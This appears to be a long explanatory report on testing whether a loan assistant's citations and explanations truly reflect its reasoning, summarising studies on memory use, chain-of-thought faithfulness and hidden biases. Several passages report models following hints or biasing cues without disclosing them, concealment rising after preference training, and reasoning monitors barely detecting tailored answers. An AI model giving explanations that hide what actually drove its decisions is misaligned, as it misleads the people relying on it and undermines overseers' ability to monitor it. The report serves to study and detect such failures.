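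|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7 |

The number in each model's name is its approximate parameter count in billions. Larger Qwen models relied on memory more, perhaps because they have stored more facts, but the differences among the three largest are within the margin of error. The Llama model relied on memory almost twice as often as the Qwen model closest in size.

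In the four models with 3 billion parameters or more, 89% to 100% of claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as claims from the passages. A missing citation therefore doesn't indicate that the model answered from memory.

### How far to move the value

The rates also depend on how wrong the new value looks. Abbas and colleagues varied the distance for two models:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-14B (%) |
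|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 18 to 40 years (used in the main test) | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3 | 17.6 |

It is sensible for a model to reject an impossible date, so the largest changes partly measure good judgment, and the smallest come closest to measuring use of the source. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found the same sensitivity to plausibility in older experiments. Models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time when Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in a passage, but followed the passage 96% of the time when Xie and colleagues (2024) gave them fluent, convincing counter-evidence.

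In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave the false value but also flagged it as doubtful. When an edited passage dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, the model repeated the date, then added that the dates seemed too high and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues counted such answers as coming from the passages. Excluding these answers would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

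The rate also depended on the prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 5.4% with no sample answers in the prompt to 12.6% with four, so a lender comparing two models should use the same prompt for both.

### The passage-title artifact

The first version of the test gave much higher rates of answering from memory because it changed the text of the passages but not their titles. For example, a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its body. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory.

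Abbas and colleagues found this when human annotators disagreed with 18 of the test's labels, 15 of them for this reason. Correcting it lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%, and for Llama-3.1-8B from 22.3% to 15.7%. After the correction, three new annotators judged 120 answers from the largest Qwen model, and their majority verdict matched the test's labels 83% of the time. In most of the remaining disagreements, the annotators attributed an answer to memory when it repeated a false value from the passages, often with an objection.

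### Changing the lender's cap to 50%

The loan case suits this test because the assistant has no good reason to prefer a remembered cap to the one in the policy.

The lender makes a test copy of its system and changes the cap in clause 4.2 from 43% to 50%. The applicant's payments are 46% of income, so the advice should reverse. (A cap of 45% would not do, because the applicant would still exceed it, and a cap of 430% would look like a typing error.) The possible results mean different things:

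| Cap stated | Advice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Approve | The assistant took the cap from the policy and acted on it |
| 43% | Refuse | The assistant used its memory, or the old number is still somewhere in the input |
| 50% | Refuse | The assistant read the new cap, but something else drove the refusal |
| Both, with an objection | Either | The assistant noticed the edit, so the lender should try a less surprising number |

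Before concluding that the assistant answered from memory, the lender has to check for its own version of the title artifact, since the old cap may remain in a chapter summary, a worked example, the assistant's standing instructions or a past decision that the search retrieved. In the full explanation, source 4 is a calculation that ends with "0.46 > 0.43". The lender's software has to rerun it with the new cap, or the assistant will receive both the old cap and the new one. After the rerun, the assistant could take the 50% from the calculation instead of clause 4.2. The lender may not mind, because the software got the number from the same policy.

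A language model may answer differently the next time, so the lender should repeat the test with several applicants between 43% and 50%. It should also lower the cap to 40% and test an applicant at 42%, for whom the advice should change from approval to refusal. An assistant that became more lenient after any edit would pass the first test but fail this one.

A pass still leaves some doubt about the original explanation, because the policy and the assistant's memory both gave 43%, and the number could have come from either or both. The test does show that the assistant follows the policy when the two disagree, which is more useful for the lender to know.

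### Why the two tests give different rates

The planting test gave rates of up to 57% and the substitution test gave at most 16% in its main version, but the tests measure different failures. Suppose the assistant reads the cap in clause 4.2 but cites whichever passage shares the most words with its sentence. It will fail the planting test because its citation will follow a planted phrase, but it will pass the substitution test because it will write 50% when the cap is changed to 50%. Now suppose it recalls 43% from training and always cites clause 4.2. It will pass the planting test because its citation won't move, but it will fail the substitution test by repeating 43%.

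Abbas and colleagues attribute the gap partly to this difference and partly to the fact that the highest planting results came from conditions designed to provoke the error. They also point to the title artifact, which had inflated their own early rates to between 12% and 22%. The artifact is a good reason to distrust those early rates, but it cannot explain the 57%, because the planting test adds words and leaves the original values in place.

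Neither test measures what share of ordinary citations are unfaithful. If the lender has time for only one, it should run the substitution test, because an assistant that ignores a new cap will give wrong advice, whereas citing the wrong page for the right cap will mostly waste the loan officer's time.

### Why support checks miss claims from memory

Ordinary support checks are faster than rerunning the assistant with edited documents, but the ones Abbas and colleagues tested were barely better than guessing at finding claims that came from memory. They scored four entailment models by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The entailment models averaged 0.53 across the six language models.

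Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalization, since a citation chosen to agree with a claim will pass a support check. That explains their own results less convincingly, because the edited passages contradict the claims from memory. With Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 claims from memory, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages. Searching the cited passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The main entailment model gave the claims from memory a higher average support score (0.33) than the claims from the passages (0.21). So these entailment models were also bad at detecting wrong numbers, which is a reason for the lender to use ordinary software to compare figures.

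### Removing passages with ContextCite

Another approach is to delete parts of the input and see how much less likely the answer becomes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed the best-known method. It splits the input documents into sentences, removes a random selection of them, and has the model compute the probability *p* of the statement it originally wrote. After repeating this at least 32 times with different selections, it fits a simple formula to the results:

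log( p / (1 − p) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* stayed in the input and 0 if the method removed it, *wᵢ* is the sentence's score, and *b* is a constant. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This is why 32 runs were enough for a 98-sentence document, whereas removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98 runs.

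The method is good at finding text that strongly influenced the model's output. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a document, the method ranked those instructions as the most influential text more than 95% of the time. It can also find a sentence that the model misread. A support check would miss that sentence because it does not support the claim.

It is much worse at telling whether the assistant remembered a fact or read it in the source. With the invented probabilities from the SelfCite example, the correct lines of the bank statements get a weight of about 7.1 for the €1,840 in payments, but clause 4.2 gets only about 1.0 for the 43% cap. The low weight suggests that the assistant could have produced the cap from memory, but doesn't show whether it did.

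Suppose two assistants both remember the old US limit of 43%, but only one reads the lender's policy. If the lender deletes clause 4.2, both can still write 43%, because the deletion removes support for the number they remember without giving them a different one. If the lender instead changes the clause to 50%, only the assistant that ignores the policy still writes 43%.

Repetition causes a similar problem. If the cap appears in three places, removing one has little effect even when the assistant depends entirely on the policy, because it can still read the cap in the other two.

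Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on the claims from Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 removals for each claim, and it scored 0.51, no better than guessing. Removing one passage at a time gave scores between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the documents, and averaged 0.79. But a deployed detector would have to check every number in an answer, because the disputed one would not be marked. Checking every number lowered the score for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.76 to 0.67.

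Even the best signals mostly measure whether the model can produce a value from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without documents for 220 of the claims. When the passages changed, its answer stayed the same for only 29 of these and changed to match the passages for the other 191. A detector that flags every claim the model can produce from memory would therefore be wrong about most of them.

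### When flagging a claim is worthwhile

Suppose the lender nevertheless puts a warning on every claim that a detector considers likely to have come from memory. A correct warning avoids the cost of a miss, and a false warning wastes the time of an officer who checks a sound citation. Let *c* be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false warning, and let *P* be the detector's precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. The average gain from each warning is:

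P × c − (1 − P) = P(1 + c) − 1

This is positive only if P > 1/(1 + c). If both errors are equally bad, more than half of the warnings have to be correct. If a miss is three times as bad as a false warning, more than a quarter have to be correct.

High precision is hard to reach because claims from memory are uncommon. If 80 of 1,000 claims (8%) came from memory, a detector that catches 70% of them gives 56 correct warnings. If it also flags 25% of the other 920 claims, it gives 230 false ones. Its precision is then 56 out of 286, or about 20%, so the warnings are worthwhile only if a miss does more than about four times as much harm as a false warning. To reach 50% precision while still catching 70%, the detector would have to flag only about 6% of the other claims instead of 25%.

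In the experiments by Abbas and colleagues, the warnings' precision never exceeded 45%, so they did more harm than good for all six models if a false alarm was as harmful as a miss. When the researchers counted a miss as three times as harmful as a false alarm, the warnings reduced total harm by 32% for the largest Qwen model, but by 7% or less for the others.

At the rates in the example, an explanation with ten claims would carry about three warnings, and four out of five warnings would be false. A lender might well consider one miss worse than four false warnings, since it could conceal that the assistant will ignore the next policy, but loan officers would soon stop reading the warnings. The lender's policy probably contains a few dozen numbers that matter. Running the substitution test on each of them whenever the model or the prompt changes would give more reliable information without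 interrupting the officers.

### Newer models and real decisions

Most of this evidence comes from small open models answering factual questions. The substitution test covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the increase with size among the Qwen models may or may not continue in today's much larger ones. The detectors need the model's internal probabilities, which the companies behind the leading models generally do not provide. The substitution test uses only the answers, so the lender can run it on any model, but an answer must contain a suitable value to change. About 70% of the answers in the main dataset did, compared with 17% and 22% in two others.

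In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on compliance decisions, which are closer to the loan case. They gave each model a case and the rule that governed it, in 20 areas such as data protection and finance, and asked whether the case complied. They then deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another area, or changed each "must" to "must not". The verdict changed in only 5% of cases after deletion, 8% after a swap and 7% after the reversal.

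Many of the cases were easy, which makes this less alarming than it looks. The four general-purpose models were about 90% accurate with the rule, and deleting it changed their accuracy by less than 4 percentage points. A model hardly needs the text of a privacy law to recognize a flagrant breach. The fifth model, a safety filter that the researchers adapted to the task, answered "compliant" to almost everything and was right about half the time.

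Sadhu and colleagues also found that the models followed the rule closely in cases where deleting it had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. This is partly because the researchers chose cases in which the rule affected the verdict. The lender should therefore test with applicants whose outcome depends on the rule. An applicant who spends 90% of their income on debt would be refused under any cap, so the lender cannot use their file to tell whether the assistant read the policy.

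Current models can also respond strongly to material they do not cite. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a borderline request for a refund or similar benefit, and three past cases that closely resembled the request. In one request, an Airbnb guest complained that the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six runs when the past cases were labeled "deny", and in all six when the same cases were labeled "approve". When explaining one approval, the model cited criterion 3 of the policy and did not mention the past cases.

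Across 65 such requests, changing the labels raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Telling it that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the effect to 22 points. The labels also swayed Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not follow the labels, but the facts of the past cases still affected both. When Yao and colleagues removed the labels and showed past cases with stronger grounds for approval, all six Claude and GPT models approved *fewer* requests, by 13 to 41 points, perhaps because the new request looked weak in comparison.

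The researchers chose close calls, so the effect on a typical request would be smaller. But many lenders would find it natural to show an assistant similar past loans. A lender that does so should change both the cap and those past decisions in its tests, even if the assistant's explanations cite only the policy.

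## Test whether the stated reasons drove the recommendation

The assistant may read the right cap, copy every figure correctly and still recommend refusal because of the applicant's postcode. To detect this, the lender has to find out what changes the recommendation. What to test depends on where the explanation comes from.

The lender's assistant explains its own recommendation. Its explanation is faithful if the stated reasons are the ones that affected the model's output. In another common design, a separate program scores the applicant and a language model explains the score. For that explanation to be faithful, an analysis has to identify correctly what moved the score, and the language model has to describe the analysis correctly. In a third design, ordinary software computes the recommendation from the stated reasons, so those reasons do determine the result, but the facts that enter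 the software may still be wrong or biased.

### Hint experiments on self-explanations

Researchers often test self-explanations by giving a model an extra reason to choose a particular answer and checking whether its explanation mentions that reason. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an early version in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models shifted toward the favored answers, but their step-by-step explanations never mentioned the biasing features.

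Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025) tested models that write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a suggested answer, an answer key in the question's metadata and an answer obtained through unauthorized access. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

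Young gave similar hints to 12 open-weight models and counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint recommended. This happened 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model may have changed in the meantime. A different automatic classifier put the overall rate at 82.6% for the same cases, so disclosure rates from different studies are hard to compare.

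How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged the unauthorized answer in 79.4% of cases, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation in only 35.5%.

Young also searched the text for keywords and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers. Young interprets this as suppression. That may be too strong, because the models were told only to select one option, and a short answer has little room to mention the hint. Either way, the loan officer and the applicant will normally see only the final answer.

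### Results on 2026 models

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. A simple hint put a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. A complex hint encoded the wrong answer in a calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4. With letters numbered from A = 0, X is 23 and D is 3. Their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to option C.

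They measured how often a model followed a hint without disclosing it, beyond what chance would explain:

undisclosed following = share of questions with the hinted answer and no acknowledgment − share with that answer when there was no hint

For simple hints, this ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints but almost always disclosed them. One explanation is that a model has to write out a hard calculation to follow a complex hint, which shows that it used the hint. However, the experiment could not distinguish models that failed to decode the hint from models that decoded it but did not follow it.

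In the loan case, the postcode resembles a simple hint. A model can treat one district as riskier than another without writing out a calculation, so the encouraging results for complex hints offer the lender little reassurance.

Dhoot and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-3, through its training. After training on example answers, it often derived the correct option, then acknowledged the conflicting hint and switched to the hinted answer. After further training on which answers people prefer, it followed hints less often but was more likely to argue for the hinted answer as if it had reached that answer independently. The share of followed hints that it concealed rose from 43% to 57%. Other models may develop differently.

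### Influences from retrieved files

The lender's assistant gets most of its evidence from retrieved files, and models disclose the influence of such material less often than that of the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They put the same evidence of the user's leanings either in the user's message or in text returned by a software tool, then checked whether the models' reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer.

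All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in undisclosed influence for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about the user's message. A lender therefore cannot rely on a prompt to make a model disclose all its real reasons.

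Having another model read the reasoning did not help much either. When GPT-5.6 Luna tried to identify the tailored answers, its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. Reading the reasoning raised its AUROC by at most 0.02 when the evidence was in the user's message, and had no detectable effect when the evidence came from a tool.

### Whether omitting a cause makes an explanation unfaithful

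Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A model's computation is spread across many parts of a network, so any short account must leave something out. In some models, more than half of the explanations labelled unfaithful in hint experiments were faithful according to other tests. Models also mentioned hints more often when allowed to reason for longer, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Unmentioned hints could still affect the answer through the reasoning, for example by changing which arguments the model made.

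This is a good reason not to call every omission a lie, though an omission alone can still be a problem for a lender. If debt and postcode both contributed to a refusal, an explanation that mentions only debt is partly true, but American rules on credit notices prohibit the lender from leaving out postcode if it was a principal reason.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using a model's written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but not treating it as a sufficient explanation without further verification.

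### Summaries of the reasoning

Users of commercial models usually cannot read the original reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for the Claude models, no display setting returns the raw text. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, and without that request, the interface returns no readable reasoning on recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which discusses the older o3 and o4-mini, also explains that users see only a summary of the reasoning.

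The model may therefore never write down the postcode, the summarizing model may omit it, or the final explanation may leave it out. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a summarizer could easily treat a passing remark about a neighborhood as a minor detail.

Anthropic does not release the raw reasoning, so the research result for Claude Opus 4.8 must also come from summaries, and the same is probably true of GPT-5.5. Some of what GPT-5.5 appeared to conceal may therefore have been in its raw reasoning but left out of the summary.

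### Predicting what the model will do next

A *counterfactual test* measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer after the input changes. If the assistant really refused because payments exceeded 43% of income, a reader should be able to predict approval for a similar applicant whose payments are 40% of income.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models. They used seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs. For each case they found a similar one that differed in at most two features. Other models then predicted the tested model's answer to the similar case, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

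normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, they gain 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average. Part of the remaining gap arises because models answer inconsistently. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, even a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer could have reached only 77.8%.

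Some explanations made predictions worse. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

The positive result also needs some caution, because most of the benefit remained when a different model wrote the explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The average gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. They see this drop as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves, but its small size suggests that much of the benefit came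 from sensible general reasons that many models share.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs this kind of test with people as well as models. A lender could ask its loan officers to predict what the assistant will recommend for a slightly different applicant.

### Hidden influences on loan decisions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for causes of a model's decisions that its explanations omit. They had seven models, most of them from 2025, decide on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. For each attribute under test, software wrote two versions of an application that were meant to differ only in that attribute. An attribute counted as an omitted cause if it shifted decisions in a consistent direction but the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

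When one sentence indicated that the applicant belonged to a minority religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved the loan 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. One applicant had the same debt-to-income ratio in both versions of the application, but the model treated it as an insurmountable concern when rejecting one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when approving the other.

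Five of the seven models favored women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Three favored applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. The rewritten applications may have differed in other ways too, although a quality check removed 42% of the candidate attributes.

The method can miss a false denial. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a dismissal, such as calling an attribute "not a factor", as a mention, so an assistant that called the postcode irrelevant but was influenced by it would look transparent. In a separate check, they gave a model secret biases through its instructions, and the method found 85% of them.

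These findings are compatible with the positive results from counterfactual tests. Suppose an assistant's decisions depend almost entirely on debt, but the applicant's postcode changes 4 decisions in every 100. An explanation that mentions only debt will predict nearly all the decisions, and the other four will barely affect its average score. A lender that wants to know whether postcodes affect decisions has to test for that specifically.

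### Putting a credit score's causes into words

Many lenders calculate risk with a conventional statistical model, which a language model can then explain. The explanation often starts from *SHAP values*, which divide a score among the model's inputs. The method begins with the average score and reveals the applicant's details one at a time, in every possible order. The SHAP value of a detail is the average change in the score when the method reveals it. The values add up to the applicant's score:

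score = average score + value₁ + value₂ + … + valueₙ

Suppose the average applicant has a 20% risk of default and this one has a 35% risk. The SHAP values might be +12 points for the debt ratio, +6 for the credit card balance and −3 for long employment.

This division can mislead when causes work together. Suppose the scoring model adds 20 points only if the debt ratio is above 43% *and* the postcode is on a list, and the method compares the applicant with someone who meets neither condition. If the method reveals the debt ratio first, the score doesn't change until the postcode adds 20 points. If it reveals the postcode first, the debt ratio adds all 20. Each therefore gets a SHAP value of 10, the average of 0 and 20. An applicant would conclude that reducing the debt removes 10 points, when it would remove all 20. Mayne and colleagues point out more generally that SHAP and LIME, a similar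 method, assume that contributions simply add up.

The language model can then misdescribe even a good set of values. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested several language models on this task, using datasets that included German Credit, a standard collection of loan applicants. Every model copied at least 90% of the applicants' details correctly on every dataset. The models were worse at describing whether a detail had helped or hurt, particularly on German Credit, where 43% of these errors involved three details that sounded bad but had lowered the predicted risk: no checking account, no or unknown savings, and a "critical" credit history.

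The models' output seemed to reflect prior assumptions about credit rather than the values in the input. When nothing in the input appeared to justify the adverse outcome, the models sometimes generated a reason with no basis in the input. The errors also affected some groups of applicants more than others because the details that triggered them were more common in those groups.

The clinical system in *NEURON* (2026) did better on a different measure. Its written explanations covered factors that made up 94% of the total SHAP weight and mentioned almost the same factors in each of 30 runs. But an explanation can mention every important factor and still be wrong about whether one raised or lowered the prediction.

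*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a check for this. A language model reads the finished text and extracts each factor's rank, direction and value. The system compares these with the SHAP table and sends mismatches back for correction. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) also favors a separate verification step, and found that a credit-risk system that followed recommended practice failed even a minimal faithfulness check. It points out that readers prefer written explanations to tables, so a wrong explanation does more harm than a wrong table.

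Researchers can also calculate SHAP values for a language model that assesses credit itself, and compare them with the reasons the model gives. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) did this for 250 applicants sampled from each dataset, because running the model many times took a lot of compute.

### Computing the decision from the stated reasons

A lender can avoid much of this uncertainty by letting ordinary software decide what to recommend. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues, called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a program and the program produces the answer. The lender can go further and write the program itself, once, so that the model only fills in the facts:

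| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Personal loan | Application form |
| Repays existing debts | No | Application form |
| Monthly income | €4,000 | Bank statements |
| Monthly debt payments | €1,840 | Bank statements |

The software recommends refusal if the product is a personal loan, the loan does not repay existing debts, and payments divided by income exceed 0.43. It then inserts the same values into a fixed sentence for the loan officer. The postcode cannot affect this step because the rule has no field for it. The statement that the applicant exceeds the cap therefore faithfully describes how the software reached its recommendation.

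An explanation that describes the rule correctly may not show how the model extracted the facts. If the bank statements leave it unclear whether the €420 car payment was the final instalment, the model might count the payment for applicants from one postcode but not for those from another. The first applicant's ratio would be 46% and the second's 35.5%, so the rule would refuse the first and pass the second. Both explanations would describe the rule correctly, but neither would show why the model treated the car payments differently. The lender has to check the extracted facts against the documents and confirm that they stay the same when only the postcode changes.

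The lender also loses flexibility. As Young notes, translation into a program does not work for open-ended reasoning. For example, an applicant may have a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. A language model could take that into account, but this rule would not. The lender could add a yes-or-no field for "stable income" and let the model fill it in, but that would move the judgment back into the extraction step, where the model's reasons are again uncertain. A safer design sends unusual cases to an officer, who must record the reasons for any exception.

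The loss seems small for a fixed cap like the one in clause 4.2. Using a language model's judgment is easier to justify where the policy requires judgment, and in those cases the lender needs to test the model's behavior.

### A test for the loan assistant

The test changes one stated reason and one unstated attribute. Unlike the substitution test on the policy, it changes only the applicant's details and leaves the cap at 43%.

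The lender starts with the original file, in which payments are €1,840 and the assistant recommends refusal. In one copy, it reduces the car payment from €420 to €280, which brings the total to €1,700, or 42.5% of income. In another, it changes only the postcode. A fourth version combines both changes. The pattern of recommendations indicates what drove the refusal:

| Payments | Postcode | Debt alone matters | Postcode alone matters | Either is enough to refuse | Both are needed to refuse |
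|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,840 | Original | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| €1,700 | Original | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| €1,840 | Changed | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| €1,700 | Changed | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |

Only the "debt alone" pattern fits the assistant's explanation. The lender also needs the version that changes both factors because, if either factor alone is enough for refusal, changing one at a time will have no effect. Without the combined version, the lender could not distinguish that case from a refusal unrelated to debt or postcode. If the assistant refuses all four versions, the lender has to look for another cause.

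As in the substitution test, the lender should make each edit everywhere in the input and run each version several times. Traces of the old postcode may remain in the statement header, a branch address or the names of local shops. Before mentioning the €120 reduction to an applicant, the lender could test it by running another version with payments of exactly €1,720.

One file can reveal a large effect but not a small one, so the lender should repeat the postcode change on many applicants, most of them close to the cap. It then counts the pairs in which the recommendation changed. Let *b* be the number of applicants refused only with the first postcode, and *c* the number refused only with the second. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also used, compares the two:

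(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Suppose that among 1,000 applicants, 30 are refused only with the first postcode and 10 only with the second. The test statistic is (30 − 10)² ÷ (30 + 10) = 10, and chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 0.2% of the time. The approval rate is 2 percentage points lower with the first postcode. A test of 100 applicants would probably miss an effect of this size. Even if four recommendations changed, all in the same direction, chance would produce a split that uneven one time in eight.

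Finally, the lender should read both explanations in every pair where the postcode changed the recommendation. If neither mentions the postcode, the explanations omit a cause. The lender should look especially for pairs where the assistant calls the same debt ratio excessive in one version and manageable in the other. The lender can then remove postcodes from the assistant's input, but it has to repeat the test afterward because the bank statements may still reveal where the applicant lives.

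## Present the explanation so that readers can catch errors

The loan officer can still catch an error that the lender's checks have missed, but has only about a minute per file to notice it and act on it. Appropriate reliance (accepting the assistant's advice only when it is right) is a better aim than greater trust, because an officer who trusts the assistant more will probably accept more of its mistakes too. An experiment can measure appropriate reliance only if some of the advice is wrong.

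### Why trust is the wrong target

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers even when the citations were picked at random, though relevant ones raised it more. In the study, 303 people each asked the chatbot ten questions of their own and rated how far they trusted the answers. Each person's answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw web pages that a search had found for the finished answer, while others saw pages picked at random from other people's questions. One citation raised trust as much as five.

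The effect of random citations disappeared when people checked them. Answers with checked random citations averaged 7.55 out of 10, no better than the 7.73 for answers without citations. People chose whether to check, so those who did may have been more suspicious to begin with.

Lower trust doesn't guarantee better decisions either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of user studies, distinguishes between skepticism, verification and reliance. An officer might doubt the 46% ratio but not open the bank statements, or open them and overlook the words "final instalment" beside the car payment. The officer might also notice those words and refuse the loan anyway because the queue is long. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few measured skepticism or verification, so they rarely show which step failed.

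### Explanations and sources have different effects

The clearest experiment on citations is in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In it, 308 American adults each received eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered every question and was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

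| Added to the answer | Agreed with right answers (%) | Agreed with wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources without explanations increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

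A cited explanation corresponds to the last row, where people accepted three in four wrong answers, barely fewer than when the answer had nothing added. The sources roughly cancelled the harm done by the explanation. By these figures, showing sources without the explanation produces more correct final answers only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate AI, people would do better with both, assuming they responded in the same way.

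People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil, for example, put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half, not two thirds. The lower agreement rate is a good reason to print the income, payments and cap in the loan explanation, because an officer can catch a wrong ratio from those numbers alone.

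In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and many of them thought its explanations described how it had reached its answers. One participant assumed source faithfulness, taking a citation to imply "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source".

### Arguments for and against the answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared kinds of explanation for people who could not easily check the answer themselves. High-school graduates each received eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned $0.25 for each one they judged correctly.

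There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, and the others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The main measure was:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted (%) | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | False trust (%) |
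|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3 | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Argument for | 66.0 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3 | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |
| Summary of reasoning | 58.5 | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| Full reasoning | 64.5 | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |

The one-sided argument raised acceptance from 57.3% to 66.0%, and false trust was lowest with the two-sided argument. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided argument helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

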